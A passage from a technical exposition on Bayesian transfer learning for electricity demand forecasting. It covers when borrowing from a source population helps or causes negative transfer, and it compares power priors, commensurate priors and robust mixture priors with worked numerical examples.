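Launay found that even vaguer priors hardly changed the posterior. This can be true of the demand parameters even if it is not true of the spread, because a spread of 0.007 ties the target to the source almost as tightly as a spread of 0.0007.

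The problem gets worse with fewer coefficients. The Poisson simulation has only two, and a flat prior on their spread then gives no valid posterior because the total probability is infinite. In this case, the analyst needs a prior informed by how much such coefficients usually vary.

### A band around 1

The French analysis relied on judging closeness to 1 by eye. A more explicit approach is to state in advance how far from 1 a coefficient may lie before the difference matters, then compute the posterior probability that it lies within that range.

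The width of the band should depend on the forecast. In Launay's simulated model, the heating effect on a day at 0°C is 14 × 3 = 42 units, so a 5% error in the slope changes demand by 2.1 units, about the same as the ordinary daily noise. A band from 0.95 to 1.05 would therefore be sensible for the slope. A coefficient with posterior mean 0.97 and standard deviation 0.02 has an 84% probability of lying inside this band. One with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.10 has only a 38% probability, because its posterior is much wider.

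A claim about the whole population involves all the coefficients at once, and the probability that they all lie inside their bands can be much lower than the probability for any one of them. If 18 coefficients were independent and each had a 90% probability of lying inside its band, the probability that all of them did would be 15%. The analyst can estimate the joint probability without assuming independence by taking the share of the sampler's draws in which every coefficient is inside its band.

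Comparing demand curves is even better than comparing coefficients. For each posterior draw, the analyst computes demand on every day of an ordinary year, once with the target's parameters and once with the source's. The analyst then multiplies the source's curve by one number so that its total matches the target's, and records the remaining gap in percent. The result does not depend on the temperature scale or on which day starts the year, and wave coefficients too small to affect demand noticeably barely change it.

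### Testing for exact equality

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each made the observed data. For the hypothesis that k is exactly 1, against the alternative that k has a normal prior centred on 1, the Bayes factor in favour of equality is the posterior density of k at 1 divided by the prior density there, both under the alternative.

The result depends heavily on the width of that prior. Suppose the estimate of k is 1.04 with a standard error of 0.02, which puts it two standard errors from 1.

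| Prior standard deviation of k | Bayes factor in favour of k = 1 | Probability that k is between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 72% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 69% |
| 100 | 677 | 69% |

A conventional significance test would narrowly reject equality at the 5% level. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the Bayes factor is also slightly against equality. With 100, the value Launay uses in the prior for q, the odds are 677 to 1 in favour of equality. The wide prior spreads its probability over values such as −60 and 85, which fit the data very badly, so the alternative as a whole predicts the data worse than equality does. This conflict between tests and Bayes factors is called Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. With a standard deviation of 100, the estimate would have to be more than four standard errors from 1 before the Bayes factor favoured the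 alternative.

The probability for the band hardly changes as the prior widens, because a wide prior has almost no effect on the posterior once the data are reasonably informative. A Bayes factor is still usable if the analyst can defend a particular prior and reports the result for several others. But exact equality is rarely a serious hypothesis about two groups of customers, whose parameters will differ at least slightly. The band is used to check whether the difference is large enough to matter.

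### Checks against simulated and held-out data

*justify my love* (2018), another post on Gelman's blog, calls the inverse-gamma prior the classic example of a prior that people wrongly think is uninformative. It argues that a vague prior is no substitute for testing the model, and lists cross-validation, data splitting, prior sensitivity analysis and posterior predictive checks, which compare real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Two of these methods can easily be used to check whether two datasets cover the same population.

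In a predictive check, the analyst draws parameters from the source's posterior, scales them to the target's total demand and simulates the target's 125 days a thousand times. For each simulation, the analyst computes a feature that should not depend on size, such as average Sunday demand divided by average Tuesday demand. If that ratio lies between 0.78 and 0.82 in nearly all the simulations but the target's actual ratio is 0.74, the target is not just a scaled copy of the source. Checking several features would show where the two groups differ, which a single overall spread cannot show.

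An analyst could split the source to see how near 1 the coefficients fall when the population is the same. The French source contains five earlier stretches from December to June, before the one that overlaps the target. The analyst could hold out each in turn, treat it as a short target, build the prior from the other years and record q and the spread. The five pairs of values would reflect ordinary variation from year to year, so if the real target's values fell well outside their range, that would be decent evidence of a different population. Launay and colleagues had only two targets and already knew how each was related to the source. Two targets are too few to estimate how often the coefficients would lead to the right conclusion about a target of unknown origin.

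### Who was in the sample

None of this establishes that the same customers are in both records. The most direct evidence is in the individual days, which the similarity method discards when it reduces the source to means and covariances.

The same overlap that leads the model to count some evidence twice should also make the two records' errors correlate on days that both cover. If customers' errors are independent, the daily errors of a source and of a random half of it have a correlation of about 0.71, while those of two separate groups have a correlation near zero. Real groups share television schedules, cloud cover and school holidays, which raise the correlation even between groups with no customers in common. The analyst would therefore need a benchmark, such as the correlation between two regions known not to overlap.

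The company's own records are better evidence of membership than any of these statistics. EDF knew that the second target was a subset of the source because it had defined the target that way. Where such records exist, they should settle membership, and the coefficients are then suited to describing how the two groups' demand differs.

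## When borrowing improves a forecast and when it makes it worse

Borrowing reduces the noise in the target's estimate but adds bias, because the source's true value rarely equals the target's. Negative transfer occurs when the bias adds more error than the noise reduction removes. For one parameter and a fixed prior, a formula gives the exact conditions under which this happens.

### The condition for a fixed prior

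In the one-parameter case, the estimate puts weight w = τ²/(τ² + v) on the target mean and the rest on the source mean. Let δ be the true gap between the two populations, and suppose for now that the source mean is exact. The target's noise adds w²v to the expected squared error, and the pull towards the source moves the estimate by (1 − w)δ, so

expected squared error = w²v + (1 − w)²δ²

Without borrowing the error is v. Borrowing is better when (1 − w)²δ² is below (1 − w²)v, and substituting the formula for w reduces this to

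δ² < v + 2τ²

In the running example, v = 40 and τ² = 10, so w = 0.2 and borrowing helps if the gap is below √60, or about 7.7. A gap of 5 gives an error of 0.04 × 40 + 0.64 × 25 = 17.6, less than half the error of 40 without borrowing. A gap of 15 makes the forecast worse, with an error of 0.04 × 40 + 0.64 × 225 = 145.6.

If τ² correctly describes how much such populations differ, δ² equals τ² on average, well inside the limit. Overstating the dissimilarity is much safer than understating it. With a true gap of 15, τ² = 225 gives an error of 34, and larger values give errors between 34 and 40.

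The limit falls as the target record grows and v shrinks. The table keeps τ² at 10.

| v (error without borrowing) | Largest gap at which borrowing helps | Error with a gap of 5 | Error with a gap of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 145.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 20.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

As the target's data grow, borrowing goes from a large gain to a very small loss when the gap is 5. When the gap is 15, the extra error from borrowing falls from 105.6 to 0.3, because the target's data eventually outweigh any fixed prior. But relative to the error without borrowing, the harm is greatest in the middle of the table, where borrowing multiplies the error by almost six.

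Error in the source estimate makes the condition harder to meet. If the source mean has variance v_H, that variance adds to δ², and borrowing helps when δ² + v_H < v + 2τ². An analyst can compensate by including v_H in τ², as the similarity prior does through Σ/l, but many don't. *Bayesian Distance-to-Set Models* (2026) describes the common practice of building the target's prior from a point estimate of the source, which ignores uncertainty that can be large unless the source is very long. The paper also warns that in a naive joint model, a noisy target can badly distort the source's estimates.

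Rescaling helps by reducing the gap δ. If the source's level is 100 and the target's is 52, the gap is 48, but a similarity coefficient of 0.5 moves the prior's centre to 50 and leaves a gap of 2. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the one of two priors centred closer to the target's best value causes less negative transfer. It defines negative transfer as the difference in expected loss between a method that uses the source and one that uses only the target, so the target-only loss cancels when two priors are compared.

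### When the data set the amount of shrinkage

With a fixed prior, the error grows without limit as the gap widens, because w does not change with the observed gap. The simplest way to make it change is to estimate τ² as the squared observed gap minus v, or as zero if that is negative. The table compares the fixed prior with this rule for v = 40, with the true gap in standard errors of the target mean (6.3 units each).

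| True gap, in standard errors | Error with τ² fixed at 10 | Error with τ² estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 27 | 35 |
| 2 | 104 | 58 |
| 3 | 232 | 57 |
| 5 | 642 | 46 |

Estimating τ² reduces the gain from borrowing when the populations match, but limits the loss when they differ to about half of the target's own error. Launay and colleagues found the same pattern in a Poisson simulation.

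The loss at intermediate gaps is unavoidable. For one or two parameters, no rule can be at least as good as the target's own estimate at every possible gap and better at some. The guarantee of James and Stein begins at three parameters and applies to the total error. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, give an upper bound for it. With d parameters, each estimated with variance 1, the total expected error is at most

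d − (d − 2)² / (d − 2 + sum of δ_j²)

With 18 parameters, the target's own estimates have a total error of 18. With borrowing, the total error is at most 2 if the source matches the target exactly, 10.5 if every gap between them is one standard error, and 16.6 if every gap is three. This limit rises as the gaps grow but stays below 18, so borrowing never increases the total error.

The proof assumes that the estimates are independent and equally precise, and that every parameter's error counts equally toward the total. A forecasting model breaks all of these assumptions because its parameters have different units and correlated errors, and some matter far more to the forecast than others. The similarity prior uses the same idea, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to it.

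### One unusual parameter

Shrinkage can reduce the total error while greatly increasing the error for one parameter. Efron and Morris show that with d components, the error for a single component can be as much as d/4 times that of its unshrunken estimate, or 4.5 times when d is 18. In their baseball example, shrinkage made the predictions worse for only three of the 18 players, including Clemente.

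Limited translation estimators cap how far any estimate can move from its own data. One version predicts 0.351 for Clemente, close to his actual 0.346. But the cap worsens the prediction for Thurman Munson, who had the lowest early average, 0.178, and batted 0.316 for the rest of the season. Full shrinkage predicts 0.244 for him and the capped version only 0.218, which increases what was already the largest error among the 18 players.

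It was impossible to tell from the early averages alone which of the two exceptional records would last. Efron and Morris expected Clemente's to last because they knew how he had batted in other years, and they had included him to test the method on an extreme case. A forecaster often has similar knowledge. For example, a target estate that is new and has electric heating in every home will probably have an exceptional heating slope, even if its other 17 parameters match the source.

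Suppose the source's slope is −3 and the target's true slope is −4.5, which a short record estimates with a standard error of 0.5. With a spread of 0.1, the prior standard deviation is 0.36, as in the earlier example. The estimate with borrowing then averages about −3.5, so on a day 14 degrees below the heating threshold the forecast is about 14 units too low on average. The target's own estimate would typically be off by 7 units on that day. Borrowing could still appear to help when results are averaged over all 18 parameters.

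### Effects that the source lacks

Multiplicative coefficients can rescale an effect in the source but cannot create one. If the source's customers have almost no air conditioning, the source's cooling slope μ_j is close to zero, and so is k_j·μ_j for any plausible k_j. The tolerance also shrinks with μ_j, so only the covariance scale l can let the target's slope move away from zero, but l applies to every parameter.

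Suppose the source estimates the cooling slope at 0.02 units per degree with a standard deviation of 0.05. The target's customers do have air conditioning, and their own data give a slope of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The other 17 parameters differ from the source's only through estimation error, and the target's variance for each is nine times the source's. With a spread near zero and no correlations, the best-fitting value of l is about 0.11.

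- The cooling slope comes out at about 0.3, a fifth of what the target's data indicate. On a day 10 degrees above the cooling threshold, the forecast is about 12 units too low.
- The prior standard deviations of the other 17 parameters triple, and the weight on the target's own noisy estimates rises from 10% to 50%. The model gives up much of the useful borrowing and still gets the cooling effect wrong.

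The opposite case, where the source has a heating effect and the target has none, is less serious because the model can represent the true coefficient of 0. If the other 17 coefficients are 1, the standard deviation of all 18 is 0.24. This increase in spread loosens the prior for every parameter, but nothing holds the heating slope at the source's value.

The simplest fix is to add an extra prior standard deviation in the parameter's own units. With 1 unit per degree, the cooling slope in the example comes out at 1.4, and l does not need to change. An analyst could also give the parameter a non-informative prior if the target's record includes enough hot days. The published equation of the French model has only a heating effect, but Launay and colleagues also set a cooling threshold in their tests, so the problem could arise in their model if the target is in the south or is a block of offices.

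### A model that fits only one population

Launay and colleagues ask for a source on which the model already fits and forecasts well, and they assume that the target follows the same equations with different parameters. The second assumption is harder to check. If many of the target's customers have solar panels, their demand from the grid falls when the sun shines, and the French model has no term for sunshine. The fitted seasonal and temperature parameters will shift to compensate for the missing term, and the similarity coefficients will reflect that shift. Forecasts for dull summer days will be too low whatever prior the analyst chooses. Plotting the target's forecast errors against sunshine would reveal this problem, which a good fit on the source does not rule out.

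### A source overtaken by events

The source's parameters can go out of date even when the same equations still hold. Suppose the heating slope was −3 for five years and −2.4 in the sixth, after many customers insulated their homes. The source posterior is centred near −2.9, and its narrow covariance reflects six years of data. If the target's record includes cold days from the sixth year, the similarity coefficient can correct the slope. If the record covers only the summer, it cannot correct the slope, and the forecast for a day 14 degrees below the threshold is about 7 units too high. Dropping the older years would remove most of this bias but make the source's estimates noisier.

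### Intervals that are too narrow

Borrowing also makes forecasts look more certain, whether or not they are more accurate. In the running example with τ² = 10, the posterior variance is 8, so the 95% interval is the estimate ± 5.5. If the true gap is zero, this interval almost always contains the true value. If the gap is 5, it does so 89% of the time, and if the gap is 15, almost never. The 95% is an average over gaps drawn from the prior, so coverage for a single target can be higher or much lower.

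A prior on τ² helps because the posterior then includes some uncertainty about the dissimilarity, but it does not fully solve the problem. *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025) lists preventing negative transfer and calibrating probabilistic predictions as major open problems, particularly when the source is only moderately large.

### A test of whether borrowing will help

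The condition δ² < v + 2τ² depends on the true gap, which is unknown. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (Obst, Ghattas and colleagues, 2021) develops a statistical test for whether borrowing helps. Its motivating case, forecasting demand for new customers from the records of established ones, is close to Launay's.

They fit a linear regression to the source, then adjust its coefficients with a limited number of gradient steps, each of which reduces the squared error on the target's data a little. The result is a weighted average of the source's estimate θ̂^H and the target's own estimate θ̂:

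W·θ̂^H + (I − W)·θ̂, with W = (I − αXᵀX)^s

Here X is the matrix of the target's regressors, α is the step size and s is the number of steps. The source's weight falls quickly for parameter combinations that the target's data determine well and slowly for the others, so the method resembles a prior centred on the source.

For a day with regressors x, the gain is the expected squared error of the target-only forecast minus that of the adjusted one:

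gain(x) = xᵀ[V − (I − W)V(I − W) − W(V_H + ΔΔᵀ)W]x

V and V_H are the covariance matrices of the target's and the source's estimates, and Δ is the vector of true gaps. With a single parameter, the gain is positive exactly when the condition derived earlier, which includes the source's error, is met.

When a model has several parameters, borrowing can help on some days and hurt on others. Suppose a model has a level and a heating slope. The target estimates have variances of 4 for the level and 0.01 for the slope, and the source estimates have no error. The true gaps between the datasets are 1 for the level and 0.5 for the slope, and the forecast gives both datasets equal weight. On a day h degrees below the heating threshold, borrowing reduces the expected squared error by 2.75 − 0.25h − 0.055h². It therefore helps on days with less than about 5 degrees of heating and hurts on colder ones.

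Obst and colleagues first tried replacing the unknown quantities in the gain with their estimates, and found that this worked poorly. Their test instead starts from the hypothesis that the gain is zero or negative, so the evidence has to justify borrowing. With G = XᵀX for the target and G_H for the source, the statistic is

(σ̂²/σ̂_H²) · [xᵀ(G⁻¹ − (I − W)G⁻¹(I − W))x − ρ²‖Wx‖²] / [xᵀWG_H⁻¹Wx]

The first term in the numerator is the noise that borrowing removes, and the second is the largest bias it could add. The denominator is the noise the source adds. The test compares the statistic with a quantile of the F distribution. The analyst has to supply ρ, an upper limit on the size of the gap in units of the target's noise.

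In the running example, the test result depends heavily on ρ. Suppose v = 40 comes from ten target observations, the source has 100 equally noisy ones, and the source's weight is 0.8. The 5% critical value is about 2.0. If the analyst is sure that the gap is at most 5, the statistic is 8.75 and the test supports borrowing. With a limit of 7, the statistic is 2.75 and the test still supports borrowing, but with a limit of 7.5 it is 0.94 and the test does not. The analyst therefore needs a bound on the gap rather than its exact size. Obst and colleagues choose ρ by trying a range of values and checking how well the test performs on the combined training data.

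One simulation used a cubic curve, with 60 target points between −3 and 1 and 600 source points between 0 and 3. With the chosen number of steps, the gain from borrowing was positive almost everywhere, and the test's decisions mostly matched the true gain. When ρ was multiplied by four, the test rejected borrowing between 0 and 1, where borrowing would have helped.

For real data, they used 8 a.m. electricity demand in two American zones from a 2012 forecasting competition. They trained on data from 2004 and forecast demand in the second zone for all of 2005.

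| | Source days | Target days | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scenario | 366 (all of 2004) | 92 (October to December) | Borrowing helps on almost all days outside the cold months, and choosing day by day with the test adds very little |
| Second scenario | 182 (April to September) | 122 (September to December) | Choosing day by day lowers the RMSE by more than 0.02 on the normalised data, compared with the target alone |

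In the second scenario, the test chose the adjusted model for the part of the year that the source covered and the target-only model for the cold months. Its error was close to that of an ideal rule that always used the better model. Two simpler ways of combining the datasets did worse than the target-only model in the first scenario and only slightly better in the second. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pair of zones, one hour of the day and one test year, and the demand model was linear and very simple.

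As the number of steps grows, the adjusted model approaches the target-only one and the gain goes to zero, but the test almost always favors borrowing. The test also requires a symmetric W and, unlike the gain formula, does not extend to other weighted averages, including a normal prior with fixed settings.

### Newer tests and a fairer baseline

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, build on this definition of gain but control borrowing by choosing how many source observations to add. Their procedure estimates how much each chunk of source data would reduce the target's prediction error, and adds the chunk only if the estimate passes a statistical test. It uses estimates in place of the unknown parameters and corrects for the noise in them, much as subtracting v corrects a squared gap. They prove that the rule avoids negative transfer with high probability in linear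 models, and report consistent gains on simulated and real data. A rule like this can stop after 200 of 1,099 source days, whereas a single decision for or against the source would use all of them or none.

Other tests check whether the two sets of coefficients are equal. *Testing relevant difference in high-dimensional linear regression with applications to detect transferability* (2025) pairs each target observation with a source observation and subtracts one from the other to get a new regression whose coefficients include the gaps. The number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller dataset, so in the French case the test would use at most 125 of the 1,099 source days. Forecasters also don't need exact equality, since borrowing helps for any gap below the limit.

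Whether borrowing improves a forecast also depends on the target-only method it is compared with. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) compares it with optimally tuned ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero and, under the paper's simplest assumptions, gives the best possible forecast from the target's data alone. In the setting the paper studies, borrowing from several fitted models cannot beat ridge regression if the tasks differ too much or the source data are too noisy, though the threshold for "too much" or "too noisy" rises with the number of models. Some of the very large gain that Launay and colleagues found in their six-month test would probably disappear if the comparison used a ridge-like prior that kept the seasonal waves to a reasonable size.

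### How large the harm can be

*A Bayesian approach to (online) transfer learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to negative transfer as target data keep arriving. It scores each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. The excess loss is this score minus the score of a forecaster who knows the true parameters.

The effect of borrowing depends mainly on whether the prior, given the source, allows the target's true value. If it does, the excess loss on the next observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of target observations. For one parameter that differs between the populations, the source does not change this rate. If the populations share j of their d parameters exactly and the source has m > n observations, the rate improves to (d − j)/n + j/m.

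If the prior rules out the true value, the excess loss per observation never falls below the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the true distribution and the nearest one the prior allows. Wu and colleagues give an example with yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst is certain that the probabilities of "yes" in the two populations differ by at most 0.1, but they are 0.8 in the source and 0.6 in the target. The estimate for the target then settles at 0.7. The divergence is 0.023, so the total excess loss after 1,000 observations is about 23. With a uniform prior that ignores the source, it would be about 2.7.

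A normal prior gives every value a positive density, so the similarity prior avoids this permanent loss, except where Launay places cut-offs on a few parameters. It can still give the true value a very low density. If it does, and the target record is long, the total excess loss changes by a fixed amount, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two priors' densities at the true value.

In the running example, a prior with τ² = 10 lowers the total loss by 2.2 if the gap is 5 and raises it by 7.8 if the gap is 15, compared with a wide prior that has a standard deviation of 100. As the record lengthens, these amounts are spread over more forecasts, which matches the fading harm in the first table. A forecaster with only six months of data still bears most of the added loss, because it comes in the earliest forecasts.

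Wu and colleagues also simulated this milder case with a two-parameter classification model. The target's true values were 0.3 and 0.5, the source's were 0.8 and 0.15, and the prior was centered on the source's values with a standard deviation of 0.1. Using the source made the loss much higher, even though the prior did not rule out the target's true values.

### Checks to run before borrowing

The most direct way to check whether borrowing helps is to forecast past periods with and without the source data. For a target record that covers 2010, the analyst fits the model to January–June and forecasts July, then fits it to January–July and forecasts August, and so on to December. Each time, the source data must also stop at the end of the fitting period. The analyst should also compare these forecasts with the source's forecast rescaled to the target's size and with a target-only fit that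 uses sensible shrinkage. The results should be reported separately for each month, since borrowing can help in one season and hurt in another.

Six monthly forecasts provide only a limited check, and an analyst with data from July to December cannot test forecasts for spring, when borrowing matters most. The analyst can instead take a third population with a long record, use only its July–December data, and forecast the spring that followed. EDF, for instance, could have done this with several customer groups.

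Automatic rules based on the target's own error can fail for the same reason. Sun and Zhang compare each source's Cross-Learning Score with the cross-validation error of a model fitted to the target alone. They expect positive transfer if the score is within one standard error of that baseline, and negative transfer if it is more than five standard errors above it. In the French six-month test, the target-only model's error would look small but its predictions for the source's spring days would be very poor, so the rule would probably have rejected a very useful source.

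A second check is whether the prior conflicts with the target's data. In the running example, the prior predictive distribution for the target mean has mean 100 and variance τ² + v = 50. The observed 92 is 1.1 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable. A value of 70 would be 4.2 standard deviations away, and the analyst should then widen the prior or stop borrowing from the source. Robust mixture priors build in this response.

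The check is more useful when run separately on each parameter the target can estimate, because a single total can hide one large conflict among 17 small ones. In the air-conditioning example, the cooling slope is 4.9 standard deviations from what the source predicts, so the check would reveal the problem before it damaged the other estimates.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With v = 40 and τ² = 10, borrowing when the true gap is 10 raises the error from 40 to 65.6, but the observed gap would exceed two standard deviations of the prediction only about 26% of the time.

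Because a short record can miss harmful gaps, the analyst should also refit the model with several amounts of borrowing. Suder and colleagues relay a recommendation to include no borrowing and full borrowing among them. If next January's forecast hardly changes between a spread of 0.05 and one of 0.5, the choice of prior matters little. If it changes by 20%, the forecast depends on an assumption about similarity that the target's data cannot confirm, and the analyst should report the full range of forecasts.

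## Other ways to let the data set the amount of borrowing

Most alternatives to the similarity prior come from clinical trials. A new trial often has a small control group, while earlier trials of the same disease gave the same standard treatment to many similar patients. Statisticians want to use those patients as additional controls, but if the earlier patients were healthier than the current ones, borrowing from them makes the new treatment look worse than it is.

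We can compare the methods on the running example, where the target mean is 92 (variance 40) and the source mean is 100 (variance 4, from ten times as many observations).

### Power priors

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced the power prior in 2000. It raises the source's likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the source data)^α × initial prior

At α = 1 every source observation counts as much as a target observation, and at α = 0 the source drops out. For yes-or-no outcomes, the formula in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) multiplies the source's successes and failures by α, so at α = 0.1 a source of 200 patients counts as 20. For a normal mean with a flat initial prior, the power prior is a normal distribution centred on the source mean, and its variance is the source's variance divided by α,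 which is 4/α in the running example.

| Power, α | Prior variance | Weight on the target | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09 | 99.3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.17 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.50 | 96.0 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.91 | 92.7 |
| 0 | unlimited | 1 | 92.0 |

The covariance scale l in the similarity prior also controls the amount of borrowing, because it divides the source's covariance matrix. If all the similarity coefficients equal 1, the similarity prior is a power prior whose power has a gamma prior and can exceed 1.

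If an analyst fixes α, the amount of borrowing stays the same however badly the datasets disagree. To estimate α from the data instead, the analyst gives it a prior, usually a beta distribution. The first version of this method multiplied the powered likelihood by the prior for α. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains the problem with this. A likelihood is defined only up to a constant factor C, which normally cancels, but raising the likelihood to the power α leaves a factor of C^α that changes the posterior for α. For example, recording demand in kilowatts instead of megawatts divides each day's probability density by 1,000. With 1,099 source days, the change of unit alone would push α almost to zero. The normalised power prior removes the problem by rescaling the prior for θ, at each value of α, so that its total probability is 1.

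### What the power's posterior says about similarity

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that the posterior for α is not a reliable measure of similarity, because it need not concentrate near 1 when datasets match. Its example uses two trials comparing the drugs fidaxomicin and vancomycin for a type of infectious diarrhoea. The trials are about equally precise and have nearly identical risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, but starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for α is still nearly uniform.

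The reason lies in how α affects the data. Write v for the variance of the target's estimate and v_H for the source's. Given α, the gap between the two estimates has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v + v_H/α. If the gap is exactly zero, its density is proportional to

1 / √(v + v_H/α)

As the target's record grows, v goes to zero and this expression becomes proportional to √α. Multiplying it by a Beta(p, q) prior gives a limiting posterior of Beta(p + ½, q), even if the target data match the source exactly. With a uniform prior, the mean of α rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. The posterior probability that α is below 0.5 is still 35%, and the probability that it is above 0.9 is only 15%.

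If both records grow at the same rate, the posterior for α depends only on the ratio of their sizes, so it does not concentrate at 1 either. A target much smaller than the source is even less informative about α. With the ten-to-one ratio of the running example, the posterior mean of α would be 0.53 if the target mean were 100, and it is 0.50 with the actual target mean of 92. The resulting estimate is 98.1, the same as averaging over the uniform prior without using the target data to update α.

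Pawel and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the unit of information about similarity is the dataset and that there are only two, a point the earlier discussion of τ² touched on. A model with more parameters provides more to compare. By the same algebra, each parameter contributes a factor of √α, so if 18 parameters match exactly and the target determines them precisely, a uniform prior on α leads to a Beta(10, 1) posterior with a mean of 0.91.

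The posterior for α can move much further in the other direction, toward zero. When the target's estimate is very precise, the posterior density includes the factor exp(−αd²/2), where d is the gap between the two estimates in units of the source's standard error. A gap of three standard errors still gives only a low peak near 0.1. But if the discrepancy is real, d grows without limit as the source's record lengthens, and *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that α eventually goes to zero. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) cites simulations from 2010 in which the normalised prior discounted large datasets more than the analysts might want.

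A small power is therefore weak evidence that two populations differ in a way that matters. Suppose the source's level is 100 with a standard error of 0.1, and a very long target record puts the target's level at 101. The gap is ten standard errors and the posterior mean of α is about 0.03, although a forecaster would call the two levels practically the same. A posterior for α that is spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 is just as hard to interpret, because identical datasets can produce it. Launay's finding that l was no guide to similarity is therefore not surprising.

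Pawel and colleagues still think normalised power priors are useful, because they can discount a conflicting source as heavily as necessary. For more borrowing, they suggest fixing α from outside knowledge, using a prior that favours large values, or choosing the α that makes the target's data most probable, as Gravestock and Held proposed in 2017. In the running example, this last rule gives α = 1/6 and an estimate of 97, the same results as subtracting v from the squared gap earlier. The rule sets α to 1, pooling the datasets completely, whenever the gap is below √44 (about 6.6).

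### Commensurate priors

A power prior controls how much the source counts, and only indirectly describes how far apart the two populations are. Brian Hobbs and colleagues proposed commensurate priors in 2011 to describe the difference directly. The simplest version is

θ | θ^H, τ ~ N(θ^H, τ²)

where θ^H is the source's parameter. The model learns the precision 1/τ², which it treats as a measure of how compatible ("commensurate") the datasets are. According to *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025), which brings the method to forecasting football matches, the idea goes back to Pocock's suggestion in 1976 that past results may be biased versions of current ones. The source's sampling error is a separate item, so in the running example the prior variance for the target's mean is τ² + 4.

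The amount of borrowing depends on the prior for the precision. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) tests five priors, including one from Hobbs and colleagues in which the logarithm of the precision has a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with centre 0 and scale 30. This prior puts a quarter of its probability on precisions above e³⁰, about ten trillion, and another quarter on precisions below one ten-trillionth. In practice, it gives complete pooling and no borrowing about equal probability. In the running example, the data raise the probability that the precision is above 1 from 50% to 87%, because a gap of 8 is unremarkable under complete pooling and the no-borrowing alternative spreads its probability over a much wider range of gaps. The estimate is 98.8.

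Another choice is a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow spike at a high precision with a broad slab over low precisions. *hdbayes* (2025), the paper for an R package of the same name, gives each regression coefficient its own precision and puts the default spike at about 200. *From priors to performance* (2026) uses the same kind of prior and describes the slab as roughly uniform between 0 and 3. These precisions correspond to standard deviations of 0.07 for the spike and at least 0.58 for the slab.

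These defaults suit a coefficient on a log-odds scale, where a difference of 1 is large. In the running example, both parts of the prior mostly represent differences far smaller than 8, so the estimate is about 99 whichever part the data favour. If the analyst first divides all the figures by 100, the slab allows differences much larger than the gap, and the estimate becomes 95 in the original units when the two parts start with equal weights. An analyst should therefore standardise the data or rescale the prior before using these defaults.

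Separate precisions help when one parameter differs and the rest match. In the earlier air-conditioning example, the single scale l had to weaken borrowing for all 18 parameters to accommodate the cooling slope. A commensurate prior can weaken it for that slope alone and keep it for the other 17. However, each precision is estimated from only one gap. If the target has no data on a parameter, there is no gap, and the precision keeps its prior.

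### Robust mixture priors

Heinz Schmidli and colleagues published the third widely used method in 2014. They fit a meta-analysis to several earlier trials to estimate how much trials differ, and use it to predict the parameter in a new one. They then mix this informative prior with a vague one. *Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) interprets the informative prior's weight as the probability that the new trial belongs with the old ones. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) treats the two parts as competing models, and the vague part's weight reflects scepticism about the historical data.

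The weights change because Bayes' rule multiplies each by the probability that its part gave to the observed data. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) works through a case with a placebo group of six patients. Earlier trials suggest a Beta(11, 32) prior for the response rate, with a mean of 26%. The mixture gives this prior a weight of 0.75 and a uniform prior 0.25. Suppose four of the six patients respond. The informative part gave that result a probability of 0.043 and the uniform part gave it 0.143, so the weight on the informative part becomes

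0.75 × 0.043 / (0.75 × 0.043 + 0.25 × 0.143) = 0.475

The informative prior alone would estimate the response rate at 31%, while the mixture estimates it at about 47%. In the real trial, one of the six patients responded, which fits the earlier trials well, so the weight rises to about 0.88.

For the running example, let the informative part have a variance of 10 and the vague part a variance of 400, which is the variance of a single observation if the target has ten observations. Both parts have a mean of 100 and a starting weight of 0.5.

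| Target mean | Weight on the informative part | Estimate from the informative part alone | Estimate from the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.75 | 100 | 100 |
| 92 | 0.63 | 98.4 | 96.3 |
| 88 | 0.45 | 97.6 | 92.9 |
| 80 | 0.08 | 96.0 | 82.9 |
| 70 | 0.001 | 94.0 | 72.7 |

The mixture's pull away from the target's data peaks at about 5 units, when the target mean is near 88. It then shrinks as the target mean moves further from 100, while the pull of the informative prior alone keeps growing. At a target mean of 70, a pull of 2.7 units remains because the vague part of the mixture is also centred on 100 and contains as much information as one observation.

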